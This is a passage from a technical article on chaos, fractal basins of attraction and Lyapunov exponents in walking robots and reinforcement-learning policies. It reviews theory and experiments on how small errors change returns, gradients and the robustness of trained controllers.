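On gentle slopes, the slits never cross the lower edge of the reachable region, and the boundary stays smooth. On steeper slopes, a slit crosses that edge and cuts the region in two. Later backward steps stretch, bend and cut the pieces again, so the number of slits grows faster and faster. The finished basin has infinitely many slits, with bands of falling states between bands of walking states at ever finer scales. On the steepest slopes, every slit crosses the edge and the cutting leaves no area, so the basin disappears.

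A fractal boundary makes better measurement less useful. Cover part of the state space with small squares of side ε and count the fraction f that touch the boundary. For those squares, knowing the state to within ε does not determine whether the walker falls. The fraction follows the rule

f ∝ ε^α.

In this two-dimensional map, α is 1 for a smooth boundary and between 0 and 1 for a fractal one. Suppose 10% of starts are uncertain. Measuring the state ten times more accurately reduces this to 1% if the boundary is smooth, but only to about 5% if α is 0.3. With α at 0.3, reaching 1% requires measurements more than 2,000 times as accurate as the original ones.

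On slopes between 0.0075 and 0.015 radians, the simplest walker has a steady gait with negative λ, so small errors shrink once it has settled into that gait, but the gait's basin of attraction has a fractal boundary. Two runs that start close together on opposite sides of this boundary can separate during their first steps, after which one settles into the gait and the other falls. The gait's λ doesn't measure this early separation because it is a long-run average over motion that has already settled. A walker well inside the basin does not have this problem, because a small error cannot carry it across the boundary.

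Episode length also affects which walkers are classed as successful. Calculations of the basin require only 50 steps, but near a fractal boundary a walker can take an extremely long time to fall. Two walkers that start in neighbouring states may both be upright at step 50, but by step 500 one may have fallen while the other is still walking.

### Random ground and the mean time to a fall

Real ground is uneven, so every footstep brings a new disturbance. Byl and Tedrake draw the slope at each step from a random distribution. They describe the walker as metastable, meaning it stays near its usual gait for a long time but eventually leaves it. They reduce the walker's possible states to a finite list, add one state for "fallen", and calculate the probability of moving from each state to every other in one step. The result is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present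 one.

An invented walker with three states shows how the calculation works. From a steady step, it takes another steady step with probability 0.99 and stumbles with probability 0.01. From a stumble, it recovers with probability 0.7, stumbles again with probability 0.2 and falls with probability 0.1. Once fallen, it stays down. In matrix form, with rows for the present state and columns for the next, the probabilities are:

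| | Steady | Stumbling | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Stumbling | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fallen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 1 and corresponds to the fallen state. The second, written μ₂ here to distinguish it from the Lyapunov exponent, is 0.99876. It is the fraction of upright walkers that are still upright one step later, once the effect of the starting state has faded. The mean number of steps before a fall is therefore

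M ≈ 1/(1 − μ₂) ≈ 809.

Counting stumbles gives the same number. In the long run, about 1.24% of the upright walkers are stumbling, and a tenth of those fall at the next step, which is one fall per 809 steps. On average, a walker falls after 810 steps if it starts from a steady step and after 710 if it starts from a stumble. The difference is small because the third eigenvalue is 0.19, so the influence of the starting state shrinks about fivefold with each step. A walker that survives its first stumble is soon no more likely to fall than any other.

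Byl and Tedrake's rimless wheel shows the same pattern on ground whose slope varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. Its second eigenvalue is 0.999998446, which gives a mean of about 643,600 steps before it stops. The third is 0.50009, close to the factor by which an error in speed shrinks at each step on smooth ground. Small errors therefore die out within a few steps, but the wheel still eventually fails.

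The wheel, rolling at its steady speed, stops in one step only if the ground at that step is almost level. A normal distribution with this spread produces such a step about once in 16 million steps. Failures are about 25 times more frequent than that because a few shallow steps can slow the wheel before a shallower one stops it. The wheel need not slow much, since Byl and Tedrake find that most failures start from common speeds rather than from near a standstill.

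The wheel is certain to fail on many kinds of random ground, including any with normally distributed slopes. But by the same formula, if every slope lay between 4 and 12 degrees, the wheel would always have enough speed to pass over the next spoke and would never stop.

Two walkers with stable gaits can also differ greatly in how far they walk on rough ground before falling. Byl and Tedrake compare two compass-gait walkers with different mass distributions on slopes with a mean of 4 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. One takes 180,000 steps on average before falling, and the other about 20. The first has roughly a 0.6% chance of falling within 1,000 steps, while the second has about a 0.6% chance of completing 100. On smooth ground, the second walker's basin of attraction is visibly narrower.

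Random ground also blurs the boundary between walking and falling. The region where the first walker's expected number of steps is the full 180,000 looks like a smoothed copy of its basin on even ground. Where the basin has detail finer than the disturbances, the next few steps of terrain can move a walker across several slits, so the useful quantity is the probability of a fall.

### From passive walkers to controlled robots

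Motors do not remove the boundary between walking and falling. However powerful its motors, a robot that cannot pull on the ground cannot accelerate its centre of mass downwards faster than gravity, as MIT's *Underactuated Robotics* explains. But control can make the robot much harder to topple. Byl and Tedrake gave the compass-gait walker a hip motor and a push from the toe, and had a controller choose the angle between the legs once per step. The walker then walked continuously over repeating terrain with a height range of 19.1 cm.

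The controller's footholds quickly settled into a fixed pattern on the most extreme terrain, but none emerged on easier terrain. Footsteps that never repeat may therefore mean only that the walker has many safe places to step.

The slope thresholds do not carry over to robots with many joints. The simplest walker moves in a vertical plane, so it cannot fall sideways. It has no knees, its feet never slip, and the model ignores leg mass and the swing foot scuffing the ground. *Changes in fractal basin of attraction due to leg mass* (Matsuo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2024) examines how leg mass changes the basin. In models with knees and an upper body, walking can end through other transitions, and the shapes of the basins remain largely unknown. A learned policy also changes the step map, because it corrects the motion many times within each step.

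Dividing up the state space also becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Byl and Tedrake used 250 speeds for the rimless wheel, but had to reduce the compass-gait walker from four variables to three to get a fine enough grid. The simulated walker in the earlier experiments has 18 variables, so a grid with ten values for each would have a billion billion states.

Byl and Tedrake suggest estimating the mean time to a fall from experience instead of computing it on a grid. If a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it takes before falling, its expected undiscounted return is the mean number of steps it will take. Reinforcement learning methods can estimate this return, potentially on a real robot without a model of its dynamics. Because the estimate is an average over many runs, it doesn't show whether a particular small error will carry the robot across the boundary between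 walking and falling.

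## Theory linking trajectory divergence to jumps in return

The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the robot's path, so two runs that separate can end with different returns. The size of the difference depends on how fast the runs separate and on the discount factor γ, because a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t. If the runs take long enough to separate, the rewards that differ have little effect on the return.

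*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, proves a theorem about this competition between divergence and discounting. The gap between two runs grows by a factor of e^λ per step, while the weight of each reward shrinks by a factor of γ. The weighted gap therefore changes by a factor of γe^λ per step, so it shrinks exactly when λ is below −ln γ.

### Lipschitz and Hölder returns

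Below this threshold the return is Lipschitz in the starting state, so a starting error of d changes it by at most a constant times d. Above the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that

|V(s′) − V(s)| ≤ C |s′ − s|^α, with α = −ln γ / λ.

Here V(s) is the discounted return from state s, s′ is a nearby state and C is a constant. This property is Hölder continuity with exponent α, and α = 1 is the Lipschitz case. The square-root law for a grazing foot corresponds to α = 1/2.

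For a closed loop with λ = 0.16 per step, like the learned walking controller, the guarantee depends heavily on the discount factor:

| γ | Threshold −ln γ | Exponent α | Reduction in the bound from a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1 (Lipschitz) | 10-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.66 | 4.6-fold |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 1.16-fold |

At γ = 0.99, a common choice, halving the bound requires a starting error about 62,000 times smaller. The change in return still goes to zero as the error does, so the return never jumps under the theorem's assumptions. But it can change too steeply to be distinguished from a jump by any practical measurement.

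The theorem assumes that the dynamics, the policy and the cost (a negative reward) are all Lipschitz and that the states stay bounded. It also assumes that the gap between runs never exceeds a fixed multiple of d e^(λt). λ alone does not ensure this, because it is only an average.

Wang and colleagues extend the result from starting states to actions. Changing one action by da changes the return by at most a constant times |da|^α. The bound for a small change in the policy's parameters, which can alter every action in the episode, has the same exponent.

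### How the proof works

The proof splits the episode at the moment when the two runs have fully separated. Suppose the costs of the two runs at step t differ by at most K d e^(λt), where K combines the various Lipschitz constants. Costs are bounded, so they also never differ by more than some maximum M. The two limits meet at

T = (1/λ) ln(M / (K d)),

which is the predictability horizon again.

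From step T onward, discounting limits the difference in total cost to M γ^T / (1 − γ), even if the costs differ by M at every step.

Before step T, the limited divergence does the work. The differences add up to at most

K d (1 + γe^λ + (γe^λ)² + … + (γe^λ)^(T−1)).

If γe^λ is above 1, the last terms dominate. Since K d e^(λT) equals M, the sum is at most M γ^T / (γe^λ − 1).

Both parts are multiples of γ^T, and substituting the formula for T gives

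γ^T = (K d / M)^(−ln γ / λ).

The exponent α therefore reflects how much discounting has shrunk the rewards by the time the runs separate. Fast divergence makes T short, and later rewards keep most of their weight when γ is near 1.

If γe^λ is below 1, there is no need to split the episode. The series converges even over infinitely many steps, and the return changes by at most

K d / (1 − γe^λ).

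The paper has a different denominator, 1 − (λ + ln γ), which cannot be right. With γ = 0.8 and λ = 0.16, it gives a bound of 0.94 K d, which is less than the first term of the series, K d. The correct sum is about 16.3 K d. The error does not affect the conclusion that the return is Lipschitz in this case.

### A system that attains the exponent

Wang and colleagues show that no larger exponent can hold for every system that meets their assumptions. Their example is the earlier system that multiplies the state by θ at each step and stops at −1 or 1, now with a cost of |s| per step.

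A run that starts at 0 stays there and receives no penalty. A run that starts at a small distance d receives penalties of d, θd, θ²d, … until it reaches 1 at step T, and a penalty of 1 at every step after that. The discounted sum of the penalties from step T onward is γ^T / (1 − γ). Because T grows only with the logarithm of 1/d, this sum shrinks only as fast as d^α.

With θ = e^0.16 and γ = 0.99, an initial error of 0.0001 leads to a total penalty of about 59.5, out of a possible 100. Reducing the initial error ten thousandfold, to 0.00000001, cuts the penalty by less than half, to about 33.4.

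The return in this example has one cusp, at the balance point, and is Lipschitz near every other starting state, so it is not fractal.

The example also shows that runs with different outcomes can have the same return. Starts at 0.0001 and −0.0001 have exactly the same return, although one run ends at the upright extreme and the other at the fallen one. A cost that penalised only the fallen side would give the two starts different returns, but the difference would still vanish as the starts moved closer to the balance point, because the run would fall later and the fall would count less.

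### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits how rough the return can be, but does not prove that a return with λ above the threshold is rough. Wang and colleagues point out that a constant cost gives a perfectly smooth return under any dynamics. A reward of 1 for each upright step also gives a smooth return as long as no run falls, because every run then collects the same total. The exponent is tight when the difference in cost grows as fast as the difference in state.

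Episodes of finite length are a second exception. If the dynamics, policy and reward are differentiable, the return over a fixed number of steps is differentiable too, whatever the value of λ. Its slope can nevertheless be enormous. Rudd-Jones and colleagues bound it by

K_R ((γK_f)^T − 1) / (γK_f − 1),

where T is now the number of steps, K_R is the Lipschitz constant of the reward, and K_f is the largest factor by which one step of the closed loop can stretch an error. With K_f = e^0.16, γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the bound is about 8 × 10^65 times K_R. If K_R is 1 and the return lies between 0 and 100, a slope that steep could persist only over an interval about 10^−64 wide. Computer arithmetic cannot resolve such an interval. For errors of realistic size, the Hölder bound is far more informative, and it holds for the finite sum as well.

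Hard impacts can violate the theorem's assumptions. A single graze halves the exponent for the original error, and two rigid feet landing at the same time can make the return discontinuous. Models with soft contact avoid this discontinuity but have very large Lipschitz constants.

### Tests on three simulated machines

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on a pendulum, an acrobot (two linked rods with a motor at the joint between them) and a one-legged hopper, each controlled by a small neural network. For each machine, they drew the network's parameters at random, moved them in tiny steps along an estimated gradient, and plotted the discounted cost summed over 1,000 time steps.

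They also estimated smoothness by regression. They sampled many parameter settings around the first one, with standard deviation σ, and measured the variance of the cost. If the cost is Lipschitz, its variance shrinks at least as fast as σ², so a plot of log variance against log σ has a slope of about 2 or more. An exponent α below 1 would lower the slope to about 2α.

The non-chaotic pendulum had a slope of 1.980 at γ = 0.9, and its cost curve was nearly straight. The acrobot's estimated exponent at the same γ was about 0.43. By the theorem, an exponent this low would require a λ of at least 0.24 per step. The acrobot's cost curve became rougher as γ rose and looked completely jagged at 0.99.

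The hopper's cost was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8, began to look uneven at 0.9 and was jagged at 0.99. This matches the theory's prediction that the same dynamics produce rougher curves as later costs gain weight. However, the plots cannot show that a derivative fails to exist, because a sum of 1,000 terms can have finite slopes so large that the curve looks as if it has no derivative at any scale a computer can plot.

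All these policies were randomly initialised and untrained. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) later compared a hopper's landscape (its return plotted against the policy's parameters) before and after training. The landscape looked fractal around the random initial policy. After 100 rounds of training, the policy had reached a smooth region and could keep the hopper standing. A double pendulum also had a smooth landscape once training had stabilised it. But training does not always remove the divergence, since the walker's exponent of 0.16 came from a learned controller.

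### Exploding gradients

Researchers had already met this divergence as a practical problem in training. A differentiable simulator calculates the derivative of each physics step, so a program can work out how the final return depends on an early action. By the chain rule, that derivative contains the product

A(T−1) … A(2) A(1) B,

where each A(t) is the closed loop's sensitivity at step t and B is the effect of the first action on the state. When nearby runs diverge, this product grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

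Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) called this the curse of chaos in *PIPPS*. They studied a cart that must swing up a pole and balance it, a task of only about 30 control steps. At one parameter setting, gradients through the model were accurate. When they moved the parameters a moderate distance in a random direction, the variance of the gradient rose about 400,000-fold. They calculated that an accurate estimate there would need around 400 million simulated runs.

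The average return nevertheless appeared smooth across the same range. Parmas and colleagues obtained accurate gradients from a few hundred runs with likelihood-ratio estimators, which try random variations and shift the policy toward those that lead to better returns. These estimators use the value of the later return but not its derivative, so steep local slopes in the return affect the estimates less.

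*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a simulated four-legged robot. With the randomness fixed, the loss was a smooth function of the policy's parameters for runs of a few steps but became highly irregular for longer runs. Averaging over random seeds smoothed the loss considerably, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

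They also report cases in which gradients remain useful. In a simulation of discs packed into a box, gradients worked if the discs started near a stable packing, because small changes then led to the same final arrangement. From random starts, small changes led to different packings and the gradients were unreliable.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) also showed that near discontinuities, simulator gradients can be biased even when their variance is low. Suppose a robot earns 1 if its foot clears a kerb and 0 if it trips, and the height of its foot varies randomly. The reward is flat on either side of the critical height, so every simulated derivative is zero and the estimates have no variance. But aiming slightly higher raises the chance of clearing the kerb, so the true gradient of the expected reward is positive.

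More recent work has narrowed the claim that chaos makes gradients unhelpful. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes that even an exact gradient can fail to help an optimiser, but does not always. Whether it helps usually depends on the length of the simulation, the handling of contact and the conditioning of the problem. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) found that a basic policy gradient method could match or beat the widely used PPO on standard continuous control tasks if it only made more updates per round to its estimate of future returns. Such methods never differentiate through the physics, so rough landscapes need not prevent learning.

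### Why averages can be smooth

Suppose a walker falls in 10% of its runs because of random variation in its motor commands. A tiny change in posture may alter which runs end in a fall. If about as many runs switch from falling to standing as the reverse, the fall rate stays near 10%, so the average outcome is predictable even though no single run is.

For normally distributed noise in an action, the smoothing has a definite strength. If the return always lies between 0 and R, shifting the mean of one action by da changes the average return by at most about

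0.4 R da / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The Lyapunov exponent does not appear in this bound. For success or failure, R is 1. With σ = 0.05, shifting the mean action by 0.001 changes the probability of success by at most 0.8 percentage points, however chaotic the later motion. Two individual runs with the same noise and actions 0.001 apart can still diverge exponentially and end differently. Certificates based on added noise use the same effect.

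Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the smoothing with the heat equation, where the average return corresponds to temperature, the mean action to position, and the noise variance σ² to time. Fine ripples in the average return fade first. Normally distributed noise multiplies the height of a ripple of wavelength w by exp(−2π²σ²/w²). A ripple with wavelength 0.1 keeps only 0.7% of its height when σ is 0.05, but about 95% when σ is 0.005.

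### What happens as the noise shrinks

The bound on the slope of the average return grows as 1/σ. In the example above, reducing σ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the largest possible change in success probability from 0.8 to 80 percentage points. With no noise, the bound disappears and the average return is just the return of a single run.

Wang and colleagues trained the hopper with four noise levels, using five random seeds for each. Training went well with σ = 0.05 and 0.5 but was unstable with 0.005 and 5. They attribute the failure at 0.005 to the landscape being nearly as rough as it was without noise. At 5, the noise was so large that it also smoothed away the solution.

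Too little noise also makes the slope harder to estimate from returns. In the cart-pole task, the likelihood-ratio method of Parmas and colleagues succeeded in 96% of experiments at the standard noise level, but in only 57% when the noise variance was a hundred times smaller. The success rate of a method that combined both kinds of gradient fell from 99% to 82%, and adding noise back into the model's predictions raised it to 96%.

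Smoothing can hide a good policy even in a system that is not chaotic. Wang and colleagues simulated a planar quadrotor, which flips unless its two propellers push almost equally. The return has a narrow spike at the best policy. They started training from that policy, but the return dropped after one round and never recovered, because averaging had smoothed the spike away.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove a related result for the whole distribution of returns. They compare distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one histogram into another. Let K_P be the largest ratio of the distance between two next-state distributions to the distance between the states they came from. If γK_P is below 1, return distributions from nearby states differ by at most K_R / (1 − γK_P) times the distance between those states.

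Not all noise meets this condition. Adding the same random noise to every next state blurs the two distributions equally but leaves their centres as far apart as before, so K_P does not fall. The noise has to interact with the dynamics in a way that brings the distributions closer. Without noise, K_P equals K_f, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues note that the advantage over the single-run bound then disappears.

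Engineers usually switch off the noise they added during training when they deploy a policy. A physical robot still has sensor and motor noise, but the hardware determines its size, and it may be too small to smooth out the ripples in return that the training noise had hidden.

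## Experiments that perturb trained policies

Once a policy is trained, no training noise smooths the average, so the effect of a small error on a single run matters most. Some researchers have measured this effect by shifting the robot's starting state, and others by slightly changing the weights of the policy's neural network. A few have added noise to the robot's commands.

### Benettin's method

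Young and Pugeault estimated Lyapunov exponents for seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated machines. Three tasks have four state variables each: steering a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. In the other four, which have 18 state variables each, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, and a two-legged "cheetah" has to run.

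They trained three learning algorithms on every task with three random seeds each, for a total of 63 policies. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 learn directly from stored experience in the simulator. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the machine, then trains its policy on the model's predictions.

The definition of the exponent requires an infinitely small gap and an infinitely long run. Benettin's method approximates both by repeatedly measuring how much a small gap grows over a short stretch:

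1. Run the closed loop from a starting state.
2. Start a second run at a distance of 0.0001 from the first.
3. Continue both runs for ten control steps, with the policy choosing the actions in each, and measure the new gap.
4. Record the natural logarithm of the new gap divided by 0.0001.
5. Move the second run back to a distance of 0.0001 from the first, keeping the direction of the gap.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the runs have covered 1,000 control steps.

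If d(k) is the gap at the end of stretch k, the estimate is

λ ≈ (1/1000) × [ ln(d(1)/0.0001) + … + ln(d(100)/0.0001) ].

A gap that grows fivefold in every stretch gives λ = (ln 5)/10, or about 0.161 per control step.

Step 5 prevents the gap from reaching its maximum size. With an exponent of 0.16, a gap of 0.0001 reaches 1 after about 58 steps. If it then stopped growing, the remaining 942 steps would add nothing to the sum, and the estimated exponent would be about 0.009.

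A single extra run finds only the largest exponent. To find the others, Young and Pugeault used one extra run for each state variable, or 18 for the walker. At each reset they also made the gaps perpendicular to one another, because otherwise they would all turn toward the fastest-growing direction. They averaged the results over 20 starting states and found that the estimates had settled by 100 resets.

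The gap of 0.0001 is a compromise. A much smaller gap would run into rounding errors, but near a contact even 0.0001 is too large to treat as infinitesimal, because a foot may touch the ground in one run and just clear it in the other.

### High returns with positive exponents

On the three simple tasks, policies trained with SAC and TD3 had negative Lyapunov exponents, so a slightly disturbed run converged back to the undisturbed one. Dreamer V3 policies had small positive exponents on the same tasks. On the walker and cheetah tasks, policies from all three algorithms had a positive largest exponent and a negative sum of exponents, a combination that Young and Pugeault classify as chaos.

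Many of these chaotic policies still performed well. On Walker Walk, Dreamer V3 had an average return of 948.6 out of 1,000 and an exponent of 0.1614. On Walker Stand, it had its highest exponent, 0.1688, and its second-highest return, 973.0.

Young and Pugeault also calculated an exponent for the rewards, which measures whether the rewards of two neighbouring runs move apart. On the simple tasks, this exponent was negative even for Dreamer V3, whose states diverged. The cart and pole it controlled kept moving unpredictably, but within a small region where the reward was high.

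The reward exponents were positive on the walker and cheetah tasks, where a policy with a good average reward could still have bad runs. When Young and Pugeault nudged a SAC-controlled walker at the start of each run, in the same direction but by different amounts, some runs earned far less total reward than others.

The two walkers whose torsos started 0.0005 degrees to either side of the same angle, and so 0.001 degrees apart, also ran under SAC. If that policy's exponent was close to 0.16, the difference would grow about 3,000-fold in 50 steps, to roughly 3 degrees. The rewards of the two runs visibly separated at about that point.

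As a baseline, Young and Pugeault tested a controller that sent no commands. The Lyapunov exponents were zero on every task, which they take as evidence that the learned policies directly influence stability. This comparison is weak for the walkers, because a walker with no motor commands collapses. A small shift in the position of a body lying on the ground stays the same size, whereas an upright body has to balance.

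### Penalising divergence during training

Young and Pugeault then tried to reduce the exponents by changing how Dreamer V3 trains its policy. Dreamer V3's learned model is partly random, so repeated predictions from the same state give different futures. They generated three such futures at a time and added the variance between them to the policy's loss. This penalised the policy for entering situations where the predictions diverged.

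| Task | λ before | λ after | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

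The "before" policies were trained without the penalty, and the "after" policies were trained separately with it. The exponent fell on six tasks but became negative only on Pointmass. It rose by more than half on Cartpole Swingup. The return fell slightly on Cartpole Balance and Walker Stand, and by about 8% on Cheetah Run.

The improvement varied greatly between tasks. On Walker Stand, an error of 0.0001 would take about 141 steps to grow to 1, up from 55. On Walker Walk, it would take 66 steps instead of 57, which hardly matters in an episode of 1,000 steps.

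Young and Pugeault also tested six of the tasks, all except Pointmass, with random noise added to every observation. The penalty clearly improved returns on four of them and made little difference on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. These gains did not match the changes in λ. Walker Stand became no more robust even though its λ fell the most, while Cartpole Swingup became more robust even though its λ rose.

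One possible reason is that the noise had a standard deviation of up to 1, whereas λ describes infinitesimal errors. The penalty may also help in ways largely unrelated to λ, since it acts on the spread of a learned model's predictions over a short horizon.

### Fine-tuning toward a reference trajectory

*GIFT*, the 2026 follow-up by Young and Pugeault, suggests that the exponents are positive because a policy only has to control the state variables that affect its reward. The reward for Humanoid Walk constrains only the height, angle and speed of the torso. An arm could swing differently on every run without reducing the reward, so training does not push the policy to correct errors in the arm's motion.

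The results on the simple tasks only partly fit this account. In pole balancing, a policy earns a high reward by keeping the whole system in one place, and SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on this task. But Dreamer V3 had positive exponents with the same reward, so the learning algorithm must matter too.

GIFT gives the policy a reason to control everything it observes. It takes a trained policy, runs it from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each, and keeps the run with the highest return as a reference. It then continues training with a new reward. At each step, it finds the point on the reference trajectory closest to the robot's current observation and takes the next point along as the target. If the robot's next observation is a distance x from this target, the reward is

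1 / ( (17/3) x² + 1 ).

The reward is 1 on the target, 0.5 at a distance of about 0.42, and 0.15 at a distance of 1. This second stage does not use the original task reward.

Young and Pugeault applied GIFT to policies trained with SAC and with PPO. They estimated the exponents from the derivatives of the simulated steps rather than with Benettin's method, so the values are not strictly comparable with those from 2024.

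| Task | λ, SAC | λ, SAC + GIFT | λ, PPO | λ, PPO + GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

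After fine-tuning, SAC's exponent on Humanoid Walk fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, while its average return rose from 919.6 to 939.7. At the original exponent, an error of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 48 steps. After fine-tuning, it would grow only about thirtyfold over the whole episode, to 0.003. In one pair of runs from the same starting position, the humanoid fell over under the original policy but stayed upright under the fine-tuned one.

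Young and Pugeault compare each fine-tuned policy with the same policy before fine-tuning, so some of the reduction could come from the extra training. However, the reduction was more than fiftyfold and the reward was designed to produce it, which is good evidence that a policy can control many of the errors that ordinary training leaves uncorrected.

The paper's summary claims that GIFT reduces the exponent about tenfold for both SAC and PPO. This is fair for SAC, where the reductions range from about 8-fold to 56-fold. For PPO, the largest reduction is about threefold, and on Walker Walk the exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

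The PPO humanoid results also show that a low exponent does not mean success. Before fine-tuning, the exponents were about 0.01, but the average returns were 83.5 for standing, 27.6 for walking and 11.8 for running, out of 1,000. Fine-tuning with GIFT lowered all three exponents further, and the returns fell to 13.3, 3.7 and 7.6. Humanoids that collapse early and then lie on the floor would produce similar exponents and returns. The reference trajectory was the best of 128 runs by a policy that had not learned the task, so following it closely was of little use.

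Young and Pugeault acknowledge other limits of GIFT. The robot may converge poorly if it starts far from the states in which it recorded the reference. The reference may pass through states that are hard to stabilise, and the reward covers only what the robot can observe.

### Which policies fall below the smoothness threshold

Wang and colleagues proved that the discounted return is Lipschitz in the starting state if λ is below −ln γ. Young and Pugeault trained all their 2024 policies with γ = 0.99, which puts the threshold at about 0.01.

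The SAC and TD3 policies on the three simple tasks fall below the threshold because their exponents are negative. None of Dreamer V3's seven average exponents fell below it without the penalty, and only Pointmass's did with the penalty. Some were much closer than others. At Cartpole Swingup's original value of λ = 0.0149, halving the guaranteed bound on the change in return requires a starting error about 2.8 times smaller, compared with tens of thousands of times smaller for Walker Walk.

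In the *GIFT* experiments, SAC also used γ = 0.99. All six of its exponents were above the threshold before fine-tuning, and five were below it afterwards. The sixth, for Walker Run, was 0.0106 ± 0.0015, so it could be above or below the threshold.

PPO used γ = 0.995, which lowers the threshold to about 0.005. None of the original PPO policies met this condition. After fine-tuning, the Humanoid Stand policy did, and the Humanoid Walk policy appeared to but was too close to the threshold to be certain. Their returns were 13.3 and 3.7, so the theorem's guarantee applies most clearly to policies that had failed at their tasks.

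The threshold also applies to the discounted return, but both papers report undiscounted totals over 1,000 steps. Without discounting, the threshold −ln γ is zero, so every positive exponent exceeds it. For a fixed episode length, the total error growth is a more useful guide. At λ = 0.0040, an error grows about 55-fold over 1,000 steps, which may be harmless if it starts small. At λ = 0.0106, it could grow 40,000-fold.

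### Small changes to a policy's weights

A change to the weights of a policy's neural network can slightly alter every action in an episode. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) made such changes with single training updates. They trained SAC, TD3 and PPO 20 times each and saved ten versions of the policy from every run, for a total of 600 policies.

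Each policy was copied 1,000 times, and each copy received a single update computed from a different random batch of data. Every updated copy then ran for up to 1,000 steps from the same starting state in a deterministic simulator, so any difference in return came from the update.

Policies with similar average returns could react very differently to an update. In one example with a simulated one-legged hopper, a policy with a leaning gait sometimes hopped faster but often failed after an update. Another policy, with an upright gait, could be slower but hardly changed.

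Rahn and colleagues counted a return as a failure if it fell below half of the policy's most common return. For many policies, a single update could cause a failure, and for the more fragile ones this happened in up to roughly 10% of cases. They found similar failure rates when they started an ant and a walker from states the robots had visited during training, rather than from the standard starting state.

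To see what went wrong, Rahn and colleagues selected fragile TD3 policies and paired a successful run with a failing one from the same set of updates. In nearly all pairs, the two runs earned rewards at almost the same rate until the failing robot suddenly misstepped. The walker fell, which ended its episode. The cheetah, whose episodes do not end early, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered and resumed its earlier pace.

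The low returns therefore came from sudden collapses rather than a slightly worse gait throughout. This resembles a walker leaving its basin of attraction, but the experiment does not show when the two runs began to diverge. Walkers in different states can earn the same reward, so their states may have differed long before one fell. Rahn and colleagues did not measure Lyapunov exponents.

Part of the jump in return comes from the rules of the task. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that ending an episode at a fall adds discontinuities. When two walkers differ by a fraction of a degree, one may cross the limit that counts as a fall and end its episode while the other keeps collecting rewards.

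Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the actions of TD3 policies, and on average the copies failed about as often as the originals. For the walker, the returns of copies and originals correlated at 0.97, but their failure rates correlated at only 0.22. A copy that walks as well as the original may therefore be much more or much less fragile.

However, there are often more stable policies nearby in parameter space. Rahn and colleagues modified TD3 to reject any update that noticeably lowered the worst returns seen after further updates. After only 40 training steps, this had reduced the failure rate more than ordinary TD3 training did. The method takes a lot of computation because each decision to accept or reject an update requires many simulated runs.

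*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) tested this kind of rejection with PPO on four simulated robots. Rejection reduced the standard deviation of returns after an update on three of them, for example from 799 to 643 on the walker, but increased it from 265 to 370 on the cheetah.

Jabs and colleagues also proposed a method that needs less computation. They trained a network to predict the whole distribution of returns and penalised policies for reaching states where this distribution had heavy tails. Like their first method, this did not make every robot more stable. The walker's standard deviation fell to 196, about 75% below that of ordinary PPO, while the cheetah's rose to 413.

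### Perturbing the commands of walking robots

The experiments so far disturb actions only indirectly, through the state or the weights. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) includes a more direct test on a hopper, a cheetah, a walker and a humanoid. It varies an optimised list of joint torques, runs each resulting list in open loop, and plots how well the robot performs.

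These plots became rougher as episodes lengthened from 1 to 20 seconds. When the network weights of trained policies were varied instead of the torques, similar plots had far fewer separate peaks. Feedback would explain the difference, because a closed-loop policy can correct an error that an open-loop robot carries to the end of the episode. But changes in weights and torques are not directly comparable, so the plots cannot show how much feedback reduces errors.

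These smooth plots are consistent with the sudden failures that Rahn and colleagues found. A landscape can have one broad peak at a coarse scale and still contain many narrow drops, which show up only when someone runs hundreds of almost identical policies.

### Perturbing the commands of robot arms

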